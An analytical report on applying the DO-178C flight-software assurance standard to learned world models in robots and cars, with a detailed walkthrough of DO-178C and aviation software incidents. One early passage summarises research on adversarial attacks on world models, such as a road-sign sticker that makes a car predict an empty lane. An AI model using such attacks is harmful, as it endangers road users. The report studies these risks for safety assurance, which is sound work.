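# Whether the assurance standard for flight-control software can be applied to learned world models in robots and vehicles

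## The proposal, and what a learned world model is

In robotics and automated driving, a world model is a neural network that predicts how the surroundings will change if the machine takes a given action. Engineers train it on recorded experience instead of writing out the rules of motion. Planning software can then try manoeuvres in the model before the machine carries one out. In the April 2026 paper *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Manoj Parmar of SovereignAI Security Labs argues that world models are safety-critical infrastructure and need "the same rigour as flight-control software or medical devices".

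Flight-control software turns the commands of a pilot or autopilot into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces. Aviation authorities approve it under DO-178C, guidance that requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do and has someone other than the developer do much of the checking. Taken literally, Parmar's comparison implies going through the tasks in DO-178C to find out which of them anyone can carry out on a learned predictor. Parmar does not do this, and compares world models with flight software only in the abstract. In the conclusion, Parmar makes a looser proposal, that engineers audit the model, its training data and its chains of predictions directly, as well as testing the finished system's output.

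### What Parmar offers in support

Most of the paper is a survey of published failures and attacks. Parmar adds five attacker profiles, four invented scenarios and a checklist in eight areas. In one scenario, a sticker on a road sign leads a car's model to predict an empty lane, and the car pulls out into oncoming traffic. Parmar calls the checklist's numerical thresholds indicative starting points. An earlier paper, *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), collected visible faults in driving models, such as parked cars that vanish from one frame of a generated video to the next.

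In small experiments, Parmar tested whether a single corrupted input does more damage in a network with memory than in one without it. The test network was a toy recurrent network with random weights that takes in 32 numbers at each step and carries 64 forward to the next. In each of 200 trials, Parmar changed the first input slightly, in the most damaging direction, and measured how far the network's internal state moved over 30 steps. The amplification ratio is that shift divided by the shift in a memoryless network that received a fresh disturbance at the step being measured.

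The ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second and 0.021 at the fifth. The first-step ratio was 0.65 in a stochastic stand-in for a more realistic design, and 0.026 in a debug checkpoint of DreamerV3, a well-known world-model algorithm, running on dummy observations. A ratio below 1 means that the disturbance did less damage in the network with memory. None of the three networks showed a "trajectory-persistent" attack, which Parmar defines as one whose ratio stays far above 1 after the first step. The disturbance also changed the toy network's predicted reward by only about 0.0009, on a total of roughly −0.5.

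Parmar warns readers not to apply the toy result to production models, but a debug checkpoint on dummy data is no evidence of robustness either. The case for flight-software rigour therefore has to rest on the paper's structural argument that errors build up over successive predictions, that the information that matters for safety is stored in numbers nobody can read directly, and that a controller acts on the result.

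### From sensor readings to a chosen manoeuvre

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Researchers apply the name to video generators as readily as to planning components. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrower definition that matters for assurance, which is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, for use in learning, planning, simulation or safety assessment.

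Such a model begins with an encoder. A single camera frame does not reveal how fast a cyclist is moving, or that a child stepped behind a van two seconds ago, so the encoder takes in the history hₜ of past observations and actions and compresses it:

zₜ = e(hₜ)

The result zₜ is the latent state, a list of numbers that represents the scene in later steps. The individual numbers usually have no assigned meaning, so no entry can be identified as, for example, "child behind van". Training determines what information the list keeps. Wang and colleagues identify a risk in this, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot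 may not have room to stop when the obstacle comes into view.

Next comes the dynamics model, which is the world model proper:

p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

A learned world model can output the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action aₜ such as gentle braking, though some designs output only a single next state. A distribution is more informative because it can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the world, since a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, however good the model is. The second is about the model, since its training data may include few such kerbs. More data reduces only the second kind.

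Small additional networks, or heads, read the predicted state and evaluate it. A reward head might score progress and comfort, and a cost head the chance of a collision. Many models also have a decoder, which turns the latent state back into something a person can inspect, such as a camera image or a map of occupied space. Planning does not require a decoder, and MuZero, a planning system that searches over possible moves, never reconstructs its observations. One reason to omit the decoder is speed. The carmaker NIO says a video-type model must predict about 8.3 million pixels per frame and claims that a latent step is about 100 times faster, according to 凤凰网's *蔚来世界模型NWM 3.0发布* (2026), a Chinese launch report. Omitting the decoder also removes the output that is easiest to inspect, though how much an assessor loses is debatable, since a convincing picture can hide wrong physics. Zeng and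 Dong (2026) similarly argue in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better-looking predictions do not necessarily make driving safer.

To look further ahead than one step, the software feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next. That chain is a rollout, and errors travel along it. Suppose each step adds a fresh error of at most ε and multiplies the error already present by a factor L. After k steps the error is at most

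ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With a small, illustrative ε of 2 centimetres in the position of a neighbouring car, the bound over 30 steps is 60 centimetres if L is 1, 3.3 metres (about the width of a lane) if L is 1.1, and under 20 centimetres if L is 0.9. The disturbance in Parmar's toy network died out because the network's dynamics shrank differences, as happens when L is below 1. A driving model cannot shrink every difference, because it must preserve some, such as a pedestrian standing half a metre further into the road.

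The last step is the choice. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) describes a typical version. The planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories, the latent world model rolls the scene forward under each, a scorer rates every predicted future on several criteria, and a weighted sum turns the ratings into one number. The car drives the candidate with the highest number:

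τ* = arg maxᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of candidate i. Taking a maximum has a side effect. If the model is too optimistic about some candidates and too pessimistic about others, the optimistic mistakes are the ones more likely to win, so the chosen manoeuvre tends to be worse than its score. In this design the developers also train the world model, the planner and the scorer together, which leaves no clean boundary at which to check one of them alone.

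Rolling out every candidate takes a lot of computation, as *ManeuverFlow* (2026) notes of an earlier system, WoTE, and some researchers now avoid it. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a model that builds one shared summary of the scene and scores 1,024 candidates by looking up each one's waypoints in that summary. This prevents errors from accumulating from step to step, but it leaves no predicted future states to compare with what the sensors record a moment later.

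### On board and off board

In this report, a model is on board when its predictions help choose the machine's actions as it runs, and off board when it serves as a simulator for training or testing. Wang and colleagues distinguish two off-board uses. A developer may train a driving policy on the model's rollouts and ship the policy without the model, or may use the model to evaluate a policy from elsewhere. A model used only for training still belongs in the safety case, because the policy can retain biases from the model's rollouts.

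Baidu's Apollo World is a current off-board example. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Wang Liang, Baidu's chief R&D architect, calls it an "examiner" for driverless cars. Older simulators replay recorded drives, in which the other traffic cannot react. If a new software version changes lanes a second earlier, the recorded cars keep to their old paths and the test is no longer valid. A learned model can, in principle, make the other cars respond.

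NIO is the closest commercial case of on-board use. In July 2024 NIO (2024) announced a world model that could simulate 216 possible scenarios in 100 milliseconds to find the best decision. China Daily's *World models new driver for auto autonomy* describes the first version, in customers' cars from May 2025, as working this way. ChinaEVHome's *Inside NIO's Smart Driving Turnaround* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NIO began sending about 700,000 users an update that outputs steering, acceleration and braking commands directly, whereas earlier versions generated sampled trajectories. Version 3.0 followed in November. *NIO unveils NWM 3.0, NOMI Intelligence 4.0 at NIO IN 2026* (Monika, 2026) reports that its attention mechanism needs one thirty-sixth of the previous on-board computing load, so at least part of the model runs in the car. These accounts do not make clear whether the car still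 compares predicted futures before it acts.

Waymo uses its world model for both driving and simulation. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo calls its Foundation Model a "world model" and derives smaller networks from it. Some of these run in the car, where they predict the behaviour of other road users and propose trajectories for a separate validation layer to check. Others run the simulator, to which Waymo (2026) has since added a model that generates camera and lidar data. Waymo does not describe the car as predicting the outcomes of several possible manoeuvres and choosing the best. According to China Daily, Huawei uses a "world engine" in the cloud for training and a second model in the vehicle for real-time decisions.

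The robot examples come from research. *Towards Safe World Models* cites DayDreamer, which applied world-model learning to physical robots. Parmar cites learned simulators, which developers use off-board to train a robot's policy before transferring it to the hardware.

An assessor cannot tell from the words "world model" in a product description whether the model runs in the vehicle. The driving system in *Latent-WAM* (2026) uses its world model in training but bypasses it entirely at run time, so only the encoder and a trajectory decoder would go into the car. Outsiders often cannot find out what commercial systems run because, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), the internal details of proprietary designs are not fully observable. The first thing to ask a manufacturer for is a list of which networks run in the vehicle and what uses their outputs.

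### The example vehicle, and three questions about transfer

To avoid that difficulty, this report uses an invented vehicle, an urban robotaxi that plans 10 times a second. Each time, it proposes 64 candidate manoeuvres, simulates each one for 30 steps of a tenth of a second, and carries out the one with the best score. Its maker also uses a larger world model as a test simulator, but never installs it in the car. The design resembles the research planners and NIO's first version more than anything a manufacturer has confirmed for its current cars.

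Sixty-four rollouts of 30 steps make 1,920 predictions per planning cycle, which is 19,200 a second and about 69 million in an hour of driving. Each rollout covers three seconds, or about 42 metres of road at 50 km/h. Because the car plans afresh every tenth of a second, it drives only the start of any manoeuvre it chooses, so a prediction error at step 30 does harm only by changing which manoeuvre the car chooses. If the car simply takes the manoeuvre with the highest score, an error that lowers all 64 scores equally has no effect. But a much smaller error could kill someone if it lifts a manoeuvre that ends in a collision from second place to first. Wang and colleagues call this kind of error "decision-critical", and average prediction accuracy does not reveal it.

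Whether the rigour of flight software can transfer to this robotaxi depends on three things, and the answers may differ.

DO-178C assigns software a level based on the worst harm its failure could contribute to, and the level determines how much evidence the applicant must provide. Anyone applying the standard to a learned world model would have to assign a level to the on-board model, and perhaps another to the simulator. They would then have to specify what extra evidence a higher level requires when the behaviour comes from data and not from written requirements.

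The standard also separates verification from development. A second engineer can check a line of flight code against the requirement it implements, but it is much less clear what that engineer should check in the robotaxi's latent state, or how independent a check is when it relies on the developer's own driving data.

Part of the standard's authority also comes from the service history of the aircraft software that authorities have approved under it, and that software is conventional code. The robotaxi's maker could adopt the grades and hire a separate verification team within a year, but it would still have no such history for a learned model.

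## How flight software is assured, step by step

When an airliner touches down, panels on top of its wings, called ground spoilers, tilt up into the airflow. They destroy the wings' lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. If they rose while the aircraft was ten metres above the runway, it would drop. This section follows the flight-control software for an invented, much simplified spoiler function from hazard to approval. Once the pilot has armed the spoilers for landing, the software raises them if both main landing-gear legs are carrying weight, or if the main wheels are turning faster than 70 knots.

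### From a hazard to a level

The work begins before anyone writes code. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has two guidelines for this stage, ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on methods for assessing their safety. According to the *DO 178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, engineers work out how each function could fail and how that would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Each such outcome is called a failure condition. For the spoiler function, one failure condition is that the panels rise while the aircraft is in the air, close to the ground, and another is that they stay down after landing and the aircraft runs out of runway.

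The safety engineers then classify each condition by severity. A catastrophic condition would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins and may kill or seriously injure a few people. A major one significantly reduces the margins or adds to the crew's workload, and a minor one does so slightly. Spoilers rising in flight near the ground is a catastrophic condition, so the software that controls them gets design assurance level A. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), issued in June, explains how to apply the current edition of ARP4754. It contains recommendations and no regulatory requirements.

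DO-178C takes the software level as given, so the assurance it provides depends on that level being right. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that if safety engineers wrongly assign Level D to software that could help to cause a catastrophe, its developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. Assigning too high a level only wastes effort.

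| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision, modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the applicant, the company seeking approval, must demonstrate. Some objectives require independence, meaning that the verification is done by someone other than the developer or by a tool that does the equivalent. Published counts of these objectives disagree. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, another tool supplier, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, while other counts give 30, 18, 5 and 2. The gap of three at every level matches the number of objectives for liaison with the certification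 authority, which are the same at all four levels. However, LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* lists only tables A-3 to A-7 and A-9 in DO-178C's Annex A as calling for independence, and the liaison table is not one of these.

The lower series also matches the objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out. Quality assurance contributes two objectives at Level D and five from Level C upwards. Level B adds 13 verification objectives to those five, for a total of 18. The higher series most likely includes the liaison objectives by mistake.

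The number of objectives added at each level varies widely. Level C has 36 more than Level D because it also covers the detailed design and the source code. Level D applicants need not supply source code. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains this change as a way to ease the use of bought-in components. Level B adds only seven objectives to Level C: three on compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three on whether the low-level requirements, software architecture and source code are verifiable, and one on decision coverage. Level A adds two more, a stricter coverage measure and a check on code inserted by the compiler or other build tools. The larger change from Level B to Level A is the rise from 18 to 30 in the number of objectives that must be checked independently.

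Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the guidance on airborne software from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, so it cannot trade one objective against another. DO-178C is not compulsory. An applicant may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for that product.

### What 10⁻⁹ refers to

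Rapita Systems' table, like many summaries of DO-178C, also lists failure rates, with 10⁻⁹ beside Level A, 10⁻⁷ beside Level B and 10⁻⁵ beside Level C. These figures come from the rules for aircraft systems, which the FAA explains in its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1. They do not mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Under those rules, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, from all causes together. In the example, the number applies to the event "spoilers rise in the air near the ground".

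Engineers estimate that probability from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent sensor channels falsely reports "on the ground" once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can multiply the probabilities because corrosion in one sensor does not affect the other. But if both channels run the same faulty line of code, they fail together whenever they receive the inputs that trigger the fault, so the second channel gives no protection against that fault.

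DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, and under its guidance system engineers should not use a software level as if it were one. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) observes that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not carry over to software. The level determines how hard people must look for design errors. If a robotaxi maker followed a Level A process for a world model, it could not use that to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because DO-178C does not support such a claim even for flight software.

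### Plans and requirements

Once the software's level is set, the applicant writes five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification describes for the authority what the software does, its level and how the applicant intends to satisfy the objectives. For Level C and above, the applicant also sets standards for writing requirements, design and code. DO-178C fixes the objectives and suggests activities for reaching each one, but Holloway and Graydon note that the applicant may adopt other activities.

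The developers then turn the system requirements allocated to software into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. One for the spoilers might be: "When armed, command the spoilers up within 200 milliseconds of both main legs carrying weight, or of wheel speed exceeding 70 knots." At Level D, verifiers check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent. Level C adds checks that the requirements are verifiable, that they follow the applicant's standards and that any algorithms in them are accurate. Level B adds a check that they are compatible with the target computer. Much still depends on judgement because DO-178C doesn't define "accurate", and Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the parties agree on a definition elsewhere.

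Some software requirements don't come from any system requirement, and DO-178C calls these derived requirements. For example, the switches on the landing gear may chatter on a rough touchdown, so the developers may decide that the software should ignore any signal change shorter than 50 milliseconds. They must pass this requirement to the safety engineers, who can judge whether a 50-millisecond delay creates a new hazard. This is the main way the people responsible for safety learn of decisions made during software design.

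Next come the software architecture and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. The central decision in the spoiler function might end up as one statement:

`if (left_leg and right_leg) or wheels_fast then raise_spoilers; end if;`

Verifiers review each step against the one before it, checking low-level requirements against high-level ones, and code against low-level requirements and architecture. They also follow the links in both directions. This traceability reveals requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for. Reading alone does not settle every question. For example, Pothon mentions the longest time that the software can take to run, which depends on the compiler and the hardware and may need measurement as well.

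### Testing from the requirements

Test engineers write their tests from the requirements. At Levels A and B, someone other than the programmer writes the tests for the low-level requirements. A test derived from the code would tend to pass whatever the code does, even if it is wrong. It would also miss any requirement the programmer forgot to implement, because there would be no code to derive a test from.

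Normal tests use expected inputs, and robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a negative wheel speed or a signal that stops halfway through the landing roll. The values tested matter as much as the number of tests. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an output that should switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 show it off and on, but they would give the same results if the programmer had typed 5,000 instead. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 show whether the threshold is exactly 2,500. For the spoilers, the equivalent tests are at 69, 70 and 71 knots, assuming the software measures speed in whole knots.

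The verification team then checks that every requirement has adequate tests. Those tests may still miss some of the code, because the requirements do not determine its structure. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that a programmer told to double a value can write 2 × y, y + y or y ÷ 0.5. A programmer may also add a branch that no requirement mentions.

### Structural coverage and the four tests

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that it is a measurement, not a way of testing. Their tutorial deals with DO-178B, the previous edition, but DO-178C keeps the same three coverage measures.

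Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. A single test in which both legs carry weight executes the spoiler statement. That test would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", an error that would let one faulty leg switch raise the spoilers in flight.

Decision coverage requires tests that make every decision come out both true and false and that use every entry and exit point of the program. A decision is a complete true-or-false expression, here "(A and B) or C", where A means that the left leg is carrying weight, B that the right leg is, and C that the wheels are turning fast. Two tests are enough to cover this decision. In the first, A and B are true and C is false, so the spoilers should rise. In the second, only B is true, so they should stay down. A program that checked only the left leg would pass both tests.

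Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that each condition must take both values and that the tests must show each condition affecting the outcome independently. A condition is a part of the decision that contains no "and", "or" or "not", so this decision has three. The classic way to show the effect of a condition is to find two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. These four tests do so for all three:

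| Test | A: left leg | B: right leg | C: wheels fast | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair. The program that checked only the left leg now fails test 3, as does a program that uses "or" instead of "and".

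The more conditions a decision has, the more tests MC/DC saves over trying every combination, and the saving grows quickly. A decision with n separate conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. For three conditions, that is eight tests against four. For 36, it is about 69 billion against 37, and running 69 billion tests at 100 a second would take nearly 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,250 Boolean expressions in Level A software from five airborne units, 16,491 had a single condition and only two had 36 or more.

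MC/DC can still miss an error. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "A and (B or C)", all four tests would still pass, because the two expressions differ only when A is false and C is true, and none of the tests uses that combination. With this error, an aircraft that touched down on its right leg with its wheels already spinning would keep its spoilers down. A test written from the requirement, with fast wheels and no weight on either leg, would catch the mistake. That test could also replace test 4, because DO-178C's wider definition, as Pothon explains, accepts pairs in which another condition changes without influencing the result. Both sets give the same coverage figure, so an assessor has to read the tests as well as the percentage.

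### What uncovered code reveals

When the tests leave some code unexecuted, the team must first find out why. Sometimes the requirement exists but a test is missing. For example, the spoiler requirements might specify what to do if a wheel-speed sensor fails, but no test simulates that failure. The team then writes a new test from that requirement.

In other cases the code is sensible but the requirement is missing. A programmer may have added a branch that keeps the spoilers down when hydraulic pressure is low, because the panels might otherwise rise on only one wing. The team then has to write the requirement, send it to the safety engineers if it is derived, and test the code against it. A test written only to execute the branch would raise the coverage figure but leave the programmer's decision unreviewed.

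Code may also have no requirement behind it. For example, a command that raised the spoilers on a test rig may have survived into the flight version. DO-178C calls this extraneous code, and the team must remove it. Pothon describes one exception, for code that demonstrably never reaches the executable program, with procedures to keep it out of later releases. Deactivated code, by contrast, traces to requirements because it may serve another variant of the aircraft. It can stay, but the design needs a mechanism to prevent accidental activation.

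Developers measure coverage mainly to search for unintended functions. Requirements-based tests can show that the intended functions work, but not that the program does nothing else. A hidden function is much less likely if those tests have also exercised all the code and every piece of code traces to a requirement.

At Level A, the coverage check extends below the source code to the machine code. A compiler can turn one source statement into several machine instructions, including branches the programmer never wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement in logic-heavy code may cover 75% or less of the resulting machine-level statements. The applicant therefore has to verify any added code that does not trace directly to the source. Teams usually measure coverage with tools, which need qualification if nobody checks their output.

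### Keeping the evidence attached to the software

All of this evidence applies to one version of the software, so the team uses configuration management to make sure that version is the one on the aircraft. The configuration management objectives apply from Level D upwards, although some records are controlled less strictly at the lower levels. The team labels every version of every item, establishes baselines, records problems, reviews changes, archives releases and controls what is loaded onto the aircraft. It also controls the development environment, because a different version of the compiler may produce slightly different machine code from the same source.

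Quality assurance checks whether people followed the plans. Its two objectives at Level D are to obtain assurance that the work complied with the approved plans and that a final conformity review took place. Level C adds three more: assurance that the plans and standards are consistent, that the work complied with the standards, and that each stage met its conditions before the next began. The staff who do this need independence at every level and the authority to have problems corrected.

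The authority also examines the work. Earlier FAA guidelines set out four reviews: after planning, during development, during verification and before final certification. In April 2017, the agency deleted part of the chapter on these reviews to allow more flexibility, according to FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017). Under FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the number of reviews, which can be zero, depends on the software level, the novelty of the product and its methods, and the applicant's experience, among other factors. Several of these factors would favor more reviews for a novel predictor from a company new to DO-178C.

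Reviewers work mainly by sampling. They may pick the requirement about wheel speed and trace it from the system requirement through design, source code and machine code to the test procedure and its result. They may also check the coverage of selected modules and the quality assurance records. At the final review, according to Rapita Systems' *SOI #4*, they may ask the applicant to rebuild the program from the archive and rerun tests to see whether the results match the earlier ones. Inspectors separately check that the version loaded for official tests is the approved one and that it starts correctly. Approval then covers the software as part of a specific product.

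### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

DO-178C lists what to demonstrate but does not explain why demonstrating all of it should make an aircraft safe. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the missing argument from the text, level by level, and then asked whether it holds. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early versions of the reconstruction, and nobody at two public presentations seriously doubted that it was faithful to the standard.

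In this reconstruction, the conclusion that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety depends on two claims: that the high-level requirements properly express the system requirements allocated to software, and that the executable program satisfies those high-level requirements. Most of the rest of the standard, including low-level requirements, structural coverage, configuration management and independence, provides reasons to trust the evidence for these claims. All the differences between Levels B and A fall into this supporting category. A higher level therefore requires stronger grounds for believing that the software is correct, without changing what "correct" means.

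Both claims are about correctness, while the conclusion is about safety. Holloway and Graydon write that treating the two as equal is not justified in general. In aviation, it is justified by the assumption that a separate safety process has produced requirements that eventually include everything needed for an acceptable level of safety. This assumption is reasonable partly because developers send derived requirements back to the safety engineers. If the requirements are still incomplete, developers can follow DO-178C faithfully and correctly implement a dangerous requirement.

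The spoiler function has such a flaw. Suppose the aircraft lands on a flooded runway in a crosswind. The left leg takes the weight, the right wing is still generating lift, and the wheels skim over the water without spinning up. A is true but B and C are false, so the spoilers stay down when the aircraft needs them to help it stop. The software has met its requirements, and this behaviour passes test 3 in the table. No DO-178C objective would expose the problem, because checking the system requirements belongs to the process described in ARP4754B.

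Holloway and Graydon conclude that DO-178C alone would not serve an industry in which software developers usually write their own requirements. They also ask whether even aviation can keep safety assessment and software development separate as software takes over more functions. The robotaxi's maker could follow every step, from the plans to the final review, but without a separate process to establish what the world model must get right, those steps would not provide an argument for safety.

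An applicant who substitutes other evidence for an objective that does not fit a learned model must show EASA that the alternative provides equivalent safety, and so needs to know what the objective contributes. Pothon notes that DO-248C, the companion document, now contains a rationale for every objective. Holloway and Graydon consulted it but often found no explanation of why a set of objectives was sufficient. Structural coverage was one of the few exceptions. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why a particular objective first applies at one level rather than another.

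## What the certification record of flight software shows

Because DO-178C does not state its safety argument, its reputation rests largely on the record of aircraft that fly with approved software. That record is very good, but it includes two crashes that killed 346 people. The credit the standard deserves depends partly on how much those crashes count against it.

### The record and the claim

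IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. The generation of airliners before heavy use of software had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. One explanation of the 10⁻⁹ figure starts from the resulting rate of one system-caused accident in 10⁷ hours. If an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, each can occur no more than once in 10⁹ hours without making safety worse.

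John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, sets out this derivation in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), where he also writes that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". The paper dates from October 2011 and Rushby revised it in or after 2012, so the statement predates the 737 MAX crashes. The claim excludes test and military flights, and it applies to airlines and airspace run to North American and Western European standards. Rushby acknowledges lesser accidents and incidents. Warning systems that depend on software have also largely stopped disoriented pilots from flying into the ground.

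Rushby also writes in the paper that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors, a claim that has held up better than the first. The evidence for it is incident reports and anecdote, because companies do not publish their internal data and outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident.

Five later or well-documented cases put both claims to the test.

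| Event | Deaths | Did the software meet its requirements? | Where the fault got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 777, 2005 | 0 | Unclear | Requirements, and the tests based on them |
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | 0 | Apparently | Design of an algorithm, and its safety assessment |
| A400M at Seville, 2015 | 4 | Apparently | Loading of engine data |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Yes | Hazard classification and system requirements |
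| Airbus A320, 2025 | 0 | Not established | Not established |

### Malaysia Airlines, 2005

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing away from Perth pitched up and rose to about 41,000 feet while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth.

The fault was in the unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and six gyroscopes and sends the results to the flight-control computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the sequence in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007). Accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001 and, unusually, went on producing high values. The unit stopped using it. But the software that chose sensors for flight control did not check the memory that recorded the failure, so after a restart it no longer recognised that number 5 had failed.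 When accelerometer 6 failed four years later, the software excluded number 6 and started using number 5 again.

Every version of the software up to that date contained the error. Other functions in version 03 suppressed its effect until a revision in December 1998, intended partly to make workshop repairs easier, exposed it again. No certification test combined a high-output failure, a restart and a second failure, because the testing requirements did not identify that sequence. The case fits Rushby's second claim only loosely. The ATSB calls the fault a software error in an algorithm, and its findings are compatible with either a missing requirement or a sound requirement with too few tests.

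The upset was less severe because the flight computer compared the unit's acceleration values with those from a backup unit and limited the extremes. Boeing had considered this function unnecessary, since early analysis had concluded that the bad outputs it guarded against could not occur, but kept it anyway.

### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

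The aircraft had three reference units that each reported the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control computers normally averaged the first two values. If one of those differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), this rule did not work for several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. On that flight, one unit produced such spikes, and the computers responded by commanding the nose down.

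Examiners found identical, uncorrupted software in all three flight-control computers, and the ATSB traced the problem to how Airbus had designed that software to handle bad data. Because all three computers handled bad data the same way, having three did not prevent the command. Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, and none exposed the flaw.

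The frequency of such accidents was also within the numerical limits of the certification rules. The ATSB classified the accident's effect as hazardous, for which the usual limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The flaw had changed an aircraft's flight path once in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### The A400M at Seville, 2015

An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015 during a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six people on board. Airbus said that three of the four engines stayed at one power setting after take-off and did not respond normally to the crew. In June 2015, Reuters reported that someone installing software had accidentally erased calibration data from those engines' control computers, which needed it to interpret engine torque readings.

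On this account, the failure lay in loading the data and checking the result, and in a system design that let the aircraft take off before the crew had a clear warning, rather than in the program itself. DO-178C treats such data files as items that need their own verification. This matters for a world model because a file of learned numbers mostly determines its behaviour.

Rushby's first claim survives this crash because the aircraft was not carrying passengers.

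### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

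On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it up, until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. MCAS acted on a false reading again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, and the crash killed 157 people.

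Investigators traced neither crash to a coding error, and MCAS did what Boeing had specified. *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) still describes the crashes as "blamed on poorly designed flight control software". Rushby's first claim now holds only if "software error" means code that departs from its requirements, a definition that excludes both crashes.

Boeing's safety engineers made the decisive choice before the software was written, when they classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. The certification rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. The lower rating depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In September 2019, the US National Transportation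 Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure, which also set off several alarms at once in the accident flights. During development, Boeing had also raised the maximum tail movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The FAA might have challenged the rating, but it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing. Rushby, writing before the crashes, describes this old practice, in which the FAA authorises company employees to carry out much of its oversight. Rushby acknowledges the "fox guarding the henhouse" objection but notes the argument that insiders know their system better than visiting reviewers and can spend more time on it. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing itself managed a unit of such employees.

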